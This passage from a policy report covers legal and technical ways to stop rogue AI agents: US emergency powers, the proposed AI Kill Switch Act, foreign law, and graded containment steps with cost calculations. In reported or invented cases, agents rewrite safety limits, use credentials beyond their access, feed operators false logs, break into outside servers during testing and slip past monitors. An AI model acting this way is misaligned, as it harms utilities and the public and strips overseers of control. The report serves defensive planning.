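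The laws already limit some of this exposure. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and CISA can protect what companies submit voluntarily. According to IRMI, an insurance industry publisher, New York's law does not let victims sue under it and leaves enforcement to the attorney general. None of these protections clearly covers what a company tells a fire chief by phone.

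A developer has good reasons to withhold information from a caller. Explaining what an agent can reach and how to disable it could help an attacker posing as a firefighter. The developer may also have promised its customers not to discuss their systems. It can confirm who the caller is by ringing back through the local dispatch centre. It can also act on what the caller says without revealing anything about its customer, for example by suspending the agent's access to the district's pumps.

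The Forum also objected to short deadlines that assume a company has already found the cause, because they lead to unreliable reports. That objection holds for a written analysis, but a crew doesn't need to know the cause to switch the pumps to manual. Arnold and Llerena suggested a simple notice during an emergency and a fuller report afterward. Legislators could require companies to send the emergency notice to anyone the agent may be harming, and bar its use in court as an admission of fault while leaving the company liable for the damage.

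## Who may order it shut down?

Even if responders reach a developer, it may refuse to switch off a customer's agent, and no single US official has a general power to compel it. The people who own the machine or rent it out can act fastest, but only on their own equipment. Officials can reach more companies but need more time, and most of their powers come from laws written for other kinds of emergency.

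| Who | What they can do or order | Against whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's staff | Withdraw the agent's credentials, switch to manual control | Their own agent and equipment | Minutes |
| Developer or host | Suspend an account, stop a model or a machine | Their own customers, under contract | Minutes to hours, once someone agrees to act |
| Incident commander, mayor or governor | Clear an area, enter a building, disconnect its power, use private property | People and property within the jurisdiction | Minutes at the scene, longer if the power needs a declared emergency |
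| Sector regulator | Require steps that protect the service | The companies it regulates | Minutes for a grid coordinator, usually days elsewhere |
| Court | Require or forbid almost any specific act | A named party within its reach | Hours at best |
| President and federal departments | Close communications facilities, direct industry, block foreign dealings, restrict exports | Depends on the law used | Hours, if officials can find a law that fits |

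### The operator, the developer and the host

An operator can withdraw its own agent's credentials without outside permission, but it needs to decide in advance which employee may do it. Otherwise, a night-shift employee who expects to be blamed for a needless outage will probably call a manager first, who may be asleep.

Developers and hosts get their authority from contracts. Amazon Web Services' standard customer agreement, for example, allows Amazon to suspend a customer immediately if the customer's use of the service poses a security risk to anyone else. Amazon doesn't have to do so, however, and a victim with no contract can only ask. An operator can negotiate a firmer commitment, such as a promise to suspend the agent within ten minutes of a call from a named person. The operator should also ask for a warning before the developer suspends the agent for any other reason, because the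 operator's pumps may depend on the agent.

A developer may also have no technical control over the agent. In an invented example from *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented space in a data centre. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and feeds the firm false logs. The licence covers what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no way to switch off the adapted copy. The firm can't withdraw all of the agent's credentials either, because the agent has created some that nobody has listed. The data centre's owner could still shut down the machines, if someone can reach the owner and the owner is willing.

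The person who can stop an agent may be someone the responders haven't thought of. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) lists what anyone giving a shutdown order has to know: where the incident is coming from, the least disruptive way to halt it, who controls that mechanism and how to contact them, and how to check that it worked. A fire chief could ask the operator these questions before asking anyone for an order.

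### The incident commander's emergency powers

An incident commander can give orders under the "police power", the general authority of US states to protect health and safety, which states share with local officials by statute. The details differ by state. In California, the governor can commandeer private property during a state of emergency, and the state must pay its reasonable value. A city or county that has declared a local emergency can issue orders to protect life and property.

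Fire officials also have powers that don't require a declaration. Under the International Fire Code, a model code that many American communities have adopted, they can have a building's utilities disconnected to remove an immediate hazard. That would include the electricity to a pump controller.

These powers work well on equipment in the commander's own town. In the invented water case, the neighbouring district's officials could order people into the district's pumping stations to disconnect the remote controls. They could not give a binding order to the city utility if it lay outside their boundaries, and the developer may be several states away. A governor's authority also generally stops at the state line.

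Even within the right state, ordering a software company to suspend an account would be a new use of these laws, and the company could reasonably challenge the order's validity in court. California's orders to clear robotaxis from an area avoid much of this doubt because the legislature created the power specifically for that purpose.

Colgan and colleagues treat cutting the electricity to a data centre as a last resort, and a weak one, though a local official might have the legal power to do it. They found that on-site backup power had kept data centres running through two recent losses of grid connection. The building may also be serving a hospital's records system, which a power cut could disrupt.

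### Regulators and the courts

A regulator can usually give orders only to the companies it regulates. Electricity has the fastest arrangement, because a reliability coordinator can give power companies binding instructions at any time. The Energy Secretary can also determine that an emergency exists and order companies to generate, deliver or transmit power, without waiting for the President. Such an order could keep power flowing, but it doesn't cover the agent. The Secretary can separately order emergency measures to protect critical grid equipment, but only after the President declares a "grid security emergency". The law defines that as a malicious electronic act, an electromagnetic pulse, a solar storm or a physical attack. An agent that acted without instructions fits none of these well.

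The EPA can issue an emergency order if a contaminant is likely to enter a public water supply and endanger health, and state and local authorities have not acted. An agent that put too much chlorine in the water would probably qualify. It is less clear that the delayed pumps would, although low pressure can let dirty water seep into pipes. Either way, the EPA would have to find out first, so local crews should not wait for it.

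The Department of Homeland Security can issue emergency cybersecurity directives, but these bind civilian federal agencies, not private companies. The department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, can still ask a developer to stop an agent, and most developers would probably take the request seriously.

A judge can order things that a regulator can't. The district could sue the city utility, the developer or both, and ask for a temporary restraining order. In federal court, a judge can grant one without hearing the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The order lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it. It can also bind others who act together with the defendant, once they know about it. Since 2010, Microsoft has used such orders to seize internet addresses that criminals were using to control networks of infected computers.

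Microsoft usually goes to court after a long investigation. A water district responding to an incident at 2 a.m. has no lawyer standing by and may not know whom to sue. Hugging Face, for example, could not have named OpenAI as a defendant until 20 July 2026, a week after Hugging Face had cut the agents off. The FBI can ask a judge for a warrant to seize machines, but it needs probable cause that someone committed a crime. If nobody directed the agent, there may be no criminal, though investigators could rarely be sure of that on the first day.

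Colgan and colleagues concluded that if private companies refuse to act, the courts are the realistic route to a shutdown. They also found that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly enough if an AI system escaped its operator's control tomorrow. A utility or state attorney general could save some hours by drafting a request for a court order in advance, with blanks for the names and evidence.

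### The President's emergency powers

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 gives the President broad discretion to declare a national emergency. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, counted 137 provisions in federal law that such a declaration makes available. Some grant sweeping powers, such as taking over communications facilities or freezing Americans' assets without a judge's approval. None was written for a runaway AI agent. Three laws come up most often in the debate.

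#### The Communications Act

Section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the President close radio stations in any declared national emergency. The President may close facilities for wire communication, a phrase that might cover internet cables, only after proclaiming a war or threat of war, so a misbehaving pump scheduler would not qualify.

The power applies to communications facilities, so the President could at most cut an agent's connections, which would leave it running. Everyone else using the same cables would also lose service. LawAI, a legal research organisation, listed section 606(c), the radio provision, among the "somewhat less promising" options in a 2024 memo, *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*. Colgan and colleagues described the legal authorities for forced disconnection as ill-suited, untested, or both. They added that officials would have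 to reach many private network companies and that missing a single path could leave the agent connected.

#### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the President direct private industry for the "national defense", which Congress has defined broadly enough to cover many civil emergencies. The government can require a company to fill government contracts first. It can also "allocate" materials, services and facilities. LawAI noted in a memo that an order could in theory make a company put other work ahead of a dangerous model, but thought such an aggressive use unlikely. No administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War.

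Critics argue that the Defense Production Act can't be used to restrict anything because it is a law about production. When critics made that argument against the Biden administration's demand for reports from AI companies, a LawAI analysis called it legally dubious. But stopping a running model would be a much bigger step than demanding a report. An analysis in Lawfare called the law's core powers an awkward fit for AI because Congress designed them for steel mills and tank factories. According to the same analysis, the law's latest extension ends in September 2026, so after that officials would first have to check that Congress had renewed it.

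The law may be more useful before an emergency than during one. It lets companies make voluntary agreements and plans of action with the President's approval, and gives them a defence against antitrust suits for carrying these out. Developers and hosts could use such an agreement to decide in advance who disconnects what.

#### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the President block transactions and freeze property in which a foreign country or person has an interest, but only to deal with a threat that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. An order could therefore cover a foreign company's AI agent, or perhaps one running on foreign servers. It would be hard to justify an order against an American model that an American utility runs in an American data centre.

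LawAI listed IEEPA among the more promising laws for overseeing AI in general. The Supreme Court has since read it more narrowly. *The Supreme Court Spurns a Presidential Power Grab* (Somin, 2026) explains that the court ruled 6 to 3 in February 2026 that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, and that the justices avoided ruling on the President's wider claims to emergency power. The decision makes creative uses of IEEPA riskier, but doesn't settle what counts as an emergency.

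### The export order of June 2026

The federal government has already forced powerful AI models offline once, using a different law. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone.

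Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the department had most likely relied on export controls. Under those rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. The department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, with no public consultation. He found the legal basis plausible for model weights, but much less clear for use of a model over the internet. The House had passed a bill in January to cover remote access, apparently because existing law didn't clearly do so.

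The two sides also disputed the facts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and obtain a working cyber weapon. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow trick that exposed a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

No court resolved any of this. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Anthropic chose to cooperate. The government let a limited set of vetted users back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

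The order shows how quickly the US government can stop a model that runs on its developer's servers. If the pump agent had used Fable, the order would have stopped it, along with every other system that relied on the model that Friday evening. But the order is a poor precedent for a control incident, because the government was worried about what people might do with the models. A company that could check its users' nationality would have kept serving Americans, so an American utility's agent would have kept running.

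### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, order an AI company to restrict or shut down its system.

#### Which systems and companies

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company is covered if it meets all of these conditions:

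- it operates such a system, or a product that contains one;
- it offers the technology to third parties, for example as an online service;
- it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

Homeland Security would update these definitions within 90 days and then every year. It might have to clarify the revenue test. If "such technology" means one particular model, the law would not cover a new model until the year after it had earned $500 million. The sponsors more likely meant a company's revenue from all its covered systems.

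A city water utility would not be covered, because it doesn't offer its agent to anyone else. The agent's developer probably would be covered if it were one of the largest.

#### What a company would have to do

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, Homeland Security would have to write rules requiring each covered company to be able to stop its system from running, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account, and shut the system down. The company would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it.

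Four kinds of event would count as covered incidents: interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, a "loss-of-control scenario", and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.

In a loss-of-control scenario, the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include disobeying instructions in a setting related to critical infrastructure, changing safety restrictions without authorisation, subverting a monitor, and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. An incident can qualify even if nobody was hurt. The pump agent that rewrote its pressure limit would arguably qualify, provided its model was expensive enough for the bill to cover.

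#### The order

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a covered incident has occurred. The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, and can range from suspending one account to a full shutdown. The company must preserve the model's weights and records, notify affected operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. CISA would then check that it had, visiting the site if necessary.

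The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider but must obey in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Fines require a hearing and run up to $2 million a day for breaking the law in general and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

The bill sets no deadline for the consultation and requires only that the company carry out these duties "as soon as practicable". The 15-day report would reach Homeland Security far too late for an emergency order, so officials would have to learn about the incident from a victim or a developer that called early.

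The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. If it doesn't pass, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress in January. Lieu will then be the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House his party controls.

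### Would it have covered the July intrusion?

Reps. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill to require a kill switch two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), an announcement from Lieu's office, presents the bill as an answer to that incident, but the bill's wording makes this doubtful.

The main obstacle is that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. The agents were being tested on ExploitGym, so OpenAI could argue that everything they did, including the break-in, was part of a structured test.

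The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of OpenAI's controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could rely on that phrase instead, and the legal dispute could last weeks.

The requirement to offer the technology to third parties may also exclude unreleased models. Broadband Breakfast noted that the breach involved a model OpenAI had not released. Because OpenAI sells other models, it would almost certainly be a covered company, but it could argue that an unreleased prototype isn't part of the technology it offers. That argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, if customers already had access to it at the time of the breach.

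Congress could remove most of the doubt by limiting the exclusion to activity that stays inside the test environment. Developers could still provoke bad behaviour in a sandbox without reporting it each time.

A shutdown order might have made little difference in July. OpenAI began stopping the test on 19 July, before it knew about the link to Hugging Face. Homeland Security could hardly have acted sooner, because it would first have had to work out whose agents were involved. The bill's requirement that CISA verify a shutdown could have helped more, since OpenAI took another ten days to find the last copy.

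### The arguments over the bill

Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, used the June export order to answer people who think the government already has the tools it needs. He wrote that Washington had to improvise with "a blunt trade instrument", with no defined thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. He compared the bill to regulators' existing powers to recall unsafe food, toys and cars. He also cited a poll in which 86% of voters supported making AI companies keep a shutdown capability, though this result did not measure support for having Homeland Security give the order.

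Legal writers have been more wary. Writing about kill-switch proposals in general, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) objected in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use such a switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. H.R. 9917 addresses some of these points better than others.

#### Who decides

The bill gives the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, but it is less clear whether a political appointee should have that power over a private company. Rozenshtein wrote that the June order came amid a feud between the administration and Anthropic, and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities. Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a government power to block dangerous models, but with an outside assessment and protection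 against political favouritism.

The bill offers some protection by requiring the Secretary to consult two other officials and report to Congress, and by letting the company go to court. But the Secretary also decides the company's request for reconsideration, and the order stays in force while the request is pending. Keeping it in force is reasonable for a few days, since an order that lapses on appeal would be useless against a fast-moving agent. A guaranteed court hearing within a week would make abuse harder without slowing the first response.

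#### What it turns off

Feldgoise and colleagues pointed out that a switch might disconnect a single chip or a whole data centre, and that broader action does more collateral damage. H.R. 9917 allows a narrow response, so in the water case Homeland Security could tell the developer to suspend only the city utility's account.

Lieu described the bill as "graduated by design", with a shutdown only when lesser measures would not be enough, but the text is less strict. When Homeland Security writes the rules on technical capability, it must consider a graduated set of measures and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The section on emergency orders doesn't repeat that duty and requires only that the action be proportionate to the incident. An official could therefore order a shutdown without first checking which hospitals or pumps depend on the model. Requiring that check in the emergency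 section would be a simple improvement.

The power also extends only to the covered company. In Colgan and colleagues' example of the licensed hacking agent, the mid-sized firm would probably earn too little to be covered, and the developer could not reach the copy. They complained that current proposals address who should decide to stop a system but neglect how to stop it.

#### On what proof

The Secretary only has to determine that a covered incident has occurred. The bill sets no standard of evidence and requires no outside assessment. A government and a company can disagree widely about the same test, as they did in the argument over Fable's safeguards.

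The threshold for loss of control is so low that, on a literal reading, an agent that changed one minor safety setting without permission could trigger the power. That would let officials act before anyone gets hurt, which responders need, but it would also give the government grounds to act against almost any large developer eventually. A sensible compromise is to require more evidence for more drastic action. A victim's report and a few matching log entries might justify suspending one account for a few hours, but a nationwide shutdown should require much more.

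#### Security and foreign customers

Other critics object to the switch itself. An opinion article in CyberScoop argued that the bill and a similar proposal would build kill switches into banking, power and water systems that need to be extremely secure. It also questioned whether any foreign government would run American agents that Washington could turn off. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), also opposed the bill.

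A company that runs a model on its own servers can already cut customers off, as Anthropic did in June, so for those models the bill would mostly regulate an existing switch. Attackers would certainly like to control a switch that could stop every utility's agent at once, and this security objection is stronger if the rules lead companies to add a remote shutdown to copies running inside a plant. Foreign customers have had good reason to worry since June, and a law with published limits might reassure them more than another unexpected letter.

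#### What would be left to the states

The FRONTIER Act, a related bill also introduced in the House, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, Broadband Breakfast reported. One of its sponsors published a summary on 19 November under which stricter state laws would survive, but bill text matching the summary had not been published by the end of November.

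Shutdown powers aren't on that list. A mayor's emergency powers and a state court's orders would probably be unaffected, because they apply to everyone, not just AI developers. California's plan to require verified ways of shutting models down could end up in dispute if Congress or the courts treated it as a rule about risk.

### The EU, the UK and China

The EU's AI Act includes the kind of power that H.R. 9917 would create, but using it can take weeks. If a national authority finds that an AI system presents a risk and breaks the rules, it can require the company to fix, withdraw or recall the system within a deadline of no more than 15 working days. If the company does nothing, the authority can ban or recall the system. A withdrawal only stops further supply, so authorities have to order a recall, which can include disabling the system, to affect customers who are already using it.

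The European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also requires operators to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk. This is the most useful of these rules in an emergency because operators are closest to the system, but the EU may delay it along with the other high-risk rules.

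The Act has a gap similar to the American bill's. It doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI's test left the laboratory only by accident, so a European lawyer would face much the same argument over the July intrusion.

The UK has no AI-specific shutdown power, but its emergency powers are very broad. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage, including disruption to water, energy or health services. The regulations can forbid activities and requisition property. The emergency doesn't have to involve an attacker, so one caused by an AI agent acting without instructions could qualify. Ministers must show that the need is urgent and that existing law may be too weak or too slow, and Parliament must approve the regulations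 within seven days. Ministers chose not to use these powers even in the Covid pandemic.

In September 2026 the British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch, as Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The headline quotes the objection that systems built in the United States would overwhelm Britain anyway. That objection is fair for models on American servers, which Britain can't easily regulate, but ministers or a British water company could still disconnect the company's pumps.

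China's government has broader powers over networks. Under the Cybersecurity Law, the State Council, China's cabinet, can approve temporary limits on communications in a region to deal with a major security incident. Regulators can also order a generative AI service to suspend operations if its provider commits a serious violation or refuses to correct one. China's emergency planning already lists AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, so officials have less need to argue about whether an emergency law applies. Restricting a whole region's network would still be a very blunt way to stop one agent, because ambulance dispatchers use the same network.

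## Should responders pause it, isolate it or shut it down?

Few incidents call for anything as drastic as cutting a region's network. Responders can often stop an agent's harmful actions with a smaller step, if someone with the authority to take it is available. But Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single place to shut them down. Stopping one part of a system will leave other parts running.

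### The options, from mildest to most drastic

| Step | What it stops | What it leaves running | Who must act | How easily they can reverse it | Evidence at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit its permissions | Chosen actions, such as changing pump settings | The agent, with all its other permissions | Operator | Very easily | Almost none |
| Revoke its credentials | Its use of the accounts and keys that staff know about | The agent, and any keys nobody has listed | Operator, or whoever issued the keys | Fairly easily, with new keys | Little |
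| Cut its network access | Commands to other machines, and messages to other agents | The agent on its own machine, and copies elsewhere | Operator or host | Easily, though other systems may have to catch up | Later log entries, if the logs use the same connection |
| Pause it | New steps by that agent | Commands already sent, other copies, and equipment on its last settings | Operator, or the developer if it runs the agent | Easily, but the agent's information may be out of date | Little, if the machine stays on |
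| Switch to the fallback | The agent's control of the service | The agent itself, unless someone also pauses it | Plant staff | Fairly easily, once staff have checked the settings | The agent's settings, if nobody notes them first |
| Stop the model at the developer or host | Every agent that depends on that account or model | Copies on other companies' machines | Developer or host | Only when that company agrees | The contents of temporary machines |
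| Power down the machines | Everything on them, including unrelated services | Copies elsewhere, and saved files that could restart the agent | Whoever controls the machines or the building | Slowly | Working memory and temporary files |

The order is approximate. Cutting the network can do more harm than a pause if the plant's own controls use the same connection.

Responders can combine several steps. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends revoking a suspect agent's credentials, blocking its outbound traffic, freezing its queue of waiting tasks and taking a snapshot (a copy of the machine's current state). A sensible start is the mildest combination that will reliably end the harm in the time available. If the agent has already got around one limit, responders should assume it can get around similar ones and choose a stronger measure.

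Revoking credentials is often the most efficient of these steps, because an agent may have created sub-agents to do parts of its work, and responders might otherwise have to stop each one separately. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a design in which revoking one credential also invalidates every credential derived from it, including those the sub-agents use. That wouldn't be enough in the invented water case, because the pump agent found a credential belonging to the neighbouring district. Even if the city utility revoked every credential it had issued, the agent could still log in to the district's pumps until the district changed its password.

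Companies have begun to sell tools for stopping or isolating AI agents. Axios describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company's account, and then block the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it. The chip maker NVIDIA says its Sentry design can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary. Sentry runs outside the computer it monitors, which should make it harder for the agent to interfere. These are sellers' claims, so operators should test the tools before relying on them.

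An agent can also obey a stop order too readily. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a stranger who changed his display name to match the owner's and told an agent to shut down. The agent did so, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. A plant therefore needs a way to confirm who is giving a stop order, or an attacker could use the emergency procedure to turn off the pumps.

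Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has done. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a cyber intelligence agency, drew attention to an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change, so someone else had to be able to put that customer back.

### Saving the evidence

Pausing an agent while leaving its machine on usually preserves the most evidence. *SoK* lists what investigators will want, including the logs, the conversation history, the documents the agent retrieved and a snapshot of its memory.

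Some protection for logs has to be in place before an incident. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with CISA, NSA and the cyber agencies of three other countries, recommends denying agents write access to their logs. It also recommends that a person approve any request to delete a log before the system carries it out.

Brennen's list of topics for an AI incident policy includes when to watch a system, when to step in, and how to record who has handled the evidence. An operator should settle these questions in advance.

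### When stopping does harm

Refineries and chemical plants have for decades had emergency shutdown systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. Feldgoise and colleagues use these systems as a model for AI kill switches. Shutdown works where engineers have made sure the plant is safer stopped than running, but stopping a town's water supply is unsafe.

If someone pauses the pump agent and does nothing else, the pumps may keep following the agent's last command, which could overfill a tank or let one run dry. The pause could therefore cause harm even if the alarm was false.

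A fallback is the manual procedure or simpler system that keeps the service running without the AI. For the pumps, it could be staff working by hand, or a basic controller that starts each pump when its tank falls to a set level. It could also be an earlier version of the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a way to return to "known-good agent behaviours". An earlier version is the riskiest option, because it may share the fault. If the same developer runs both versions, a shutdown by the developer could also disable both.

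Any fallback must work without the agent's credentials, and staff should know how long they can keep it running. A crew that can run the pumps by hand for one night may not be able to do so for a week.

A plant with no fallback can't safely shut its agent down, even if its emergency plan allows it, but it can still restrict what the agent does. In the water case, the city utility could block the agent from the shared platform but let it keep running the city's own pumps within fixed limits, with somebody watching the tank levels. That would protect the district without leaving the city's pumps unattended, and give staff time to arrange something better.

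Gruetzemacher wants automatic circuit-breakers to fail safe, so that a compromised breaker disconnects the AI rather than leaving it running. For a water utility, this is safe only if disconnecting the AI also starts the fallback.

The operator may not decide on the shutdown, either. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June, its customers had no say in the timing. McEachran (2026) warned in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that such a switch could disrupt daily operations around the world and that organisations need a plan for it.

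### Working the decision with numbers

A simple calculation shows how much a fallback changes the decision. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is real, *L* the harm that a pause now would prevent, and *C* the cost of the pause. On average, pausing is worthwhile when:

*p* × *L* > *C*

Dividing both sides by *L* gives the threshold. Staff should pause when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ *L*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a pause would cost $50,000 in overtime and extra electricity, and would prevent $5 million of harm if the alarm is real. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is real is above 1% (50,000 ÷ 5,000,000), so staff should pause even if they think there is a 95% chance that it is false. Over 20 such alarms, they would spend $1 million on pauses and expect to prevent $5 million of harm.

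The threshold rises quickly as the pause becomes more expensive:

| The plant's situation | Cost of a pause (*C*) | Pause if the chance of a real alarm is above |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback ready, staff on site | $50,000 | 1% |
| Fallback exists, but staff must come in from home | $500,000 | 10% |
| No fallback, so some customers lose water | $2 million | 40% |
| No fallback, and a hospital loses water | $6 million | Never, because the pause does more harm than it prevents |

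With a fallback ready, a rough estimate of *p* is enough. Staff only have to decide whether it is clearly above 1%, which it will be for almost any serious alarm. At a threshold of 40%, reasonable people could argue about the estimate for hours.

The same method can compare two steps. Suppose limiting the agent's permissions would cost $5,000 and prevent $3 million of the harm, while a full pause would cost $50,000 and prevent all $5 million. The pause costs $45,000 more and prevents $2 million more harm, so it is better only if *p* is above 2.25%. Below that, staff should limit the permissions and keep investigating.

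The calculation is imprecise because nobody can put an exact price on a hospital without water, and *p* is a guess. *L* should include only the harm that the pause would prevent, which is less than the total damage if copies of the agent would carry on elsewhere. A night shift shouldn't do this sum during an emergency, but managers can use it beforehand to set the rules and decide whether a fallback is worth buying.

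Responders also shouldn't base an estimate of *p* on a lack of alerts from an AI monitor. Axios reported that Anthropic tested the monitoring for its earlier Claude Opus 4.6 model on 40 simulated attacks over ten trials. Half of the attacks escaped detection in all ten trials, and the monitoring caught only eight every time. A plant operator who sees something strange may be right even if the monitor has raised no alert.

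### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI adopted a rule for pausing suspect activity, which it describes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). If the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the company's safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

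The rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. If an alert like the one about June's port sweep had the highest priority, it would now lead to a pause unless staff could show it was false.

Even if the teams meet the limit, a pause could come more than half an hour after the behaviour. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something of concern, and the teams then have another 30 minutes. At the average rate investigators found at Hugging Face, agents could take about 160 actions in that hour. According to Axios, OpenAI's longer-term goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

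Waiting half an hour to check an alarm makes sense when the alarm is probably false and the harm is growing slowly. In the plant example, a pause costs $50,000. Suppose that each half-hour of delay allows $500,000 of harm if the alarm is real, and that a 30-minute check always gives the right answer. If *p* is 5%, waiting costs $25,000 on average and saves $47,500 by avoiding needless pauses, so staff should check first. If *p* is 20%, waiting costs $100,000 and saves only $40,000, so they should pause at once. The cost and the saving are equal when *p* is about 9%. Real checks are less reliable, which strengthens the case for pausing early.

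OpenAI wrote the rule for its own research. It requires the monitoring when models at least as capable as its Sol model use tools in training or tests, and whenever the more capable Astra uses tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A pause in this setting mostly delays research, so a low threshold is reasonable. A utility could copy the rule if it has a fallback ready. Without one, it might cut off customers because of a false alarm that staff couldn't disprove in time.

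OpenAI's response in July also shows how to limit the disruption from a broad pause. The company first paused research runs of its most advanced models that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restored a more limited and secure way to run code, and reviewed the remaining work case by case. Much of the work involving Astra was still on hold in mid-August.

### Systems spread over many sites

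Suppose ten towns use the same pump agent and it fails in all of them. The developer could stop every copy with one action, but all ten utilities would then need their fallbacks at once. If the copies don't communicate, the developer can stop them town by town as crews reach the pumps. If they exchange messages, as OpenAI's agents did, stopping one might warn the others, so it is probably better to get all the crews into place and then stop every copy together.

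Gruetzemacher planned for something far worse, a catastrophe in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly. His scheme of May 2026 has three classes of containment:

- *Class 0* covers targeted measures that disrupt no more than a single data centre, such as isolating one system.
- *Class 1* restricts critical infrastructure, for example by shutting down cloud regions or parts of the network.
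- *Class 2* shuts down critical infrastructure such as power on a wide scale. It would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water.

The July intrusion would have been Class 0 at most, because OpenAI contained its agents without restricting anyone else's infrastructure.

Gruetzemacher sets the threshold for each class at roughly the damage that the containment itself would do, which is similar to weighing *L* against *C*. He also argued that leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if society can survive it, so he recommended investing in backup food supplies and power, which amount to a fallback for a whole country. For a system that resists control, he would keep each measure in place until responders have verified that the threat is gone, because dormant copies could restart once the restrictions end.

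The scheme is far from a working plan. Gruetzemacher acknowledged that the boundaries between classes are unclear and that he had not covered how to detect or verify an incident. Under his scheme, the choice between circuit-breakers and escalation depends on whether the loss of control is accidental or deliberate, but he did not explain how responders would tell.

A RAND study examined measures with worldwide reach that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considered three, and found serious problems with each:

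- *Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space* might damage the electronics an AI depends on. But buildings would shield much of the equipment, the pulses could wreck power grids, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack.
- *A global internet shutdown* could slow an AI's spread. The internet has so many alternative routes that a complete shutdown is unlikely, and a partial one would still disrupt services that people need, including those they would use to respond.
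- *Specialised AI tools* could compete with the rogue AI for computing power, or hunt it down and delete it. They would do less collateral damage, but they are speculative and might themselves escape control.

Vermeer concluded that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread around the world. He recommended planning with other countries beforehand and, above all, preventing such a crisis. He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, so his study doesn't show that those would fail. Gruetzemacher was one of the study's peer reviewers, so it is not fully independent of his scheme.

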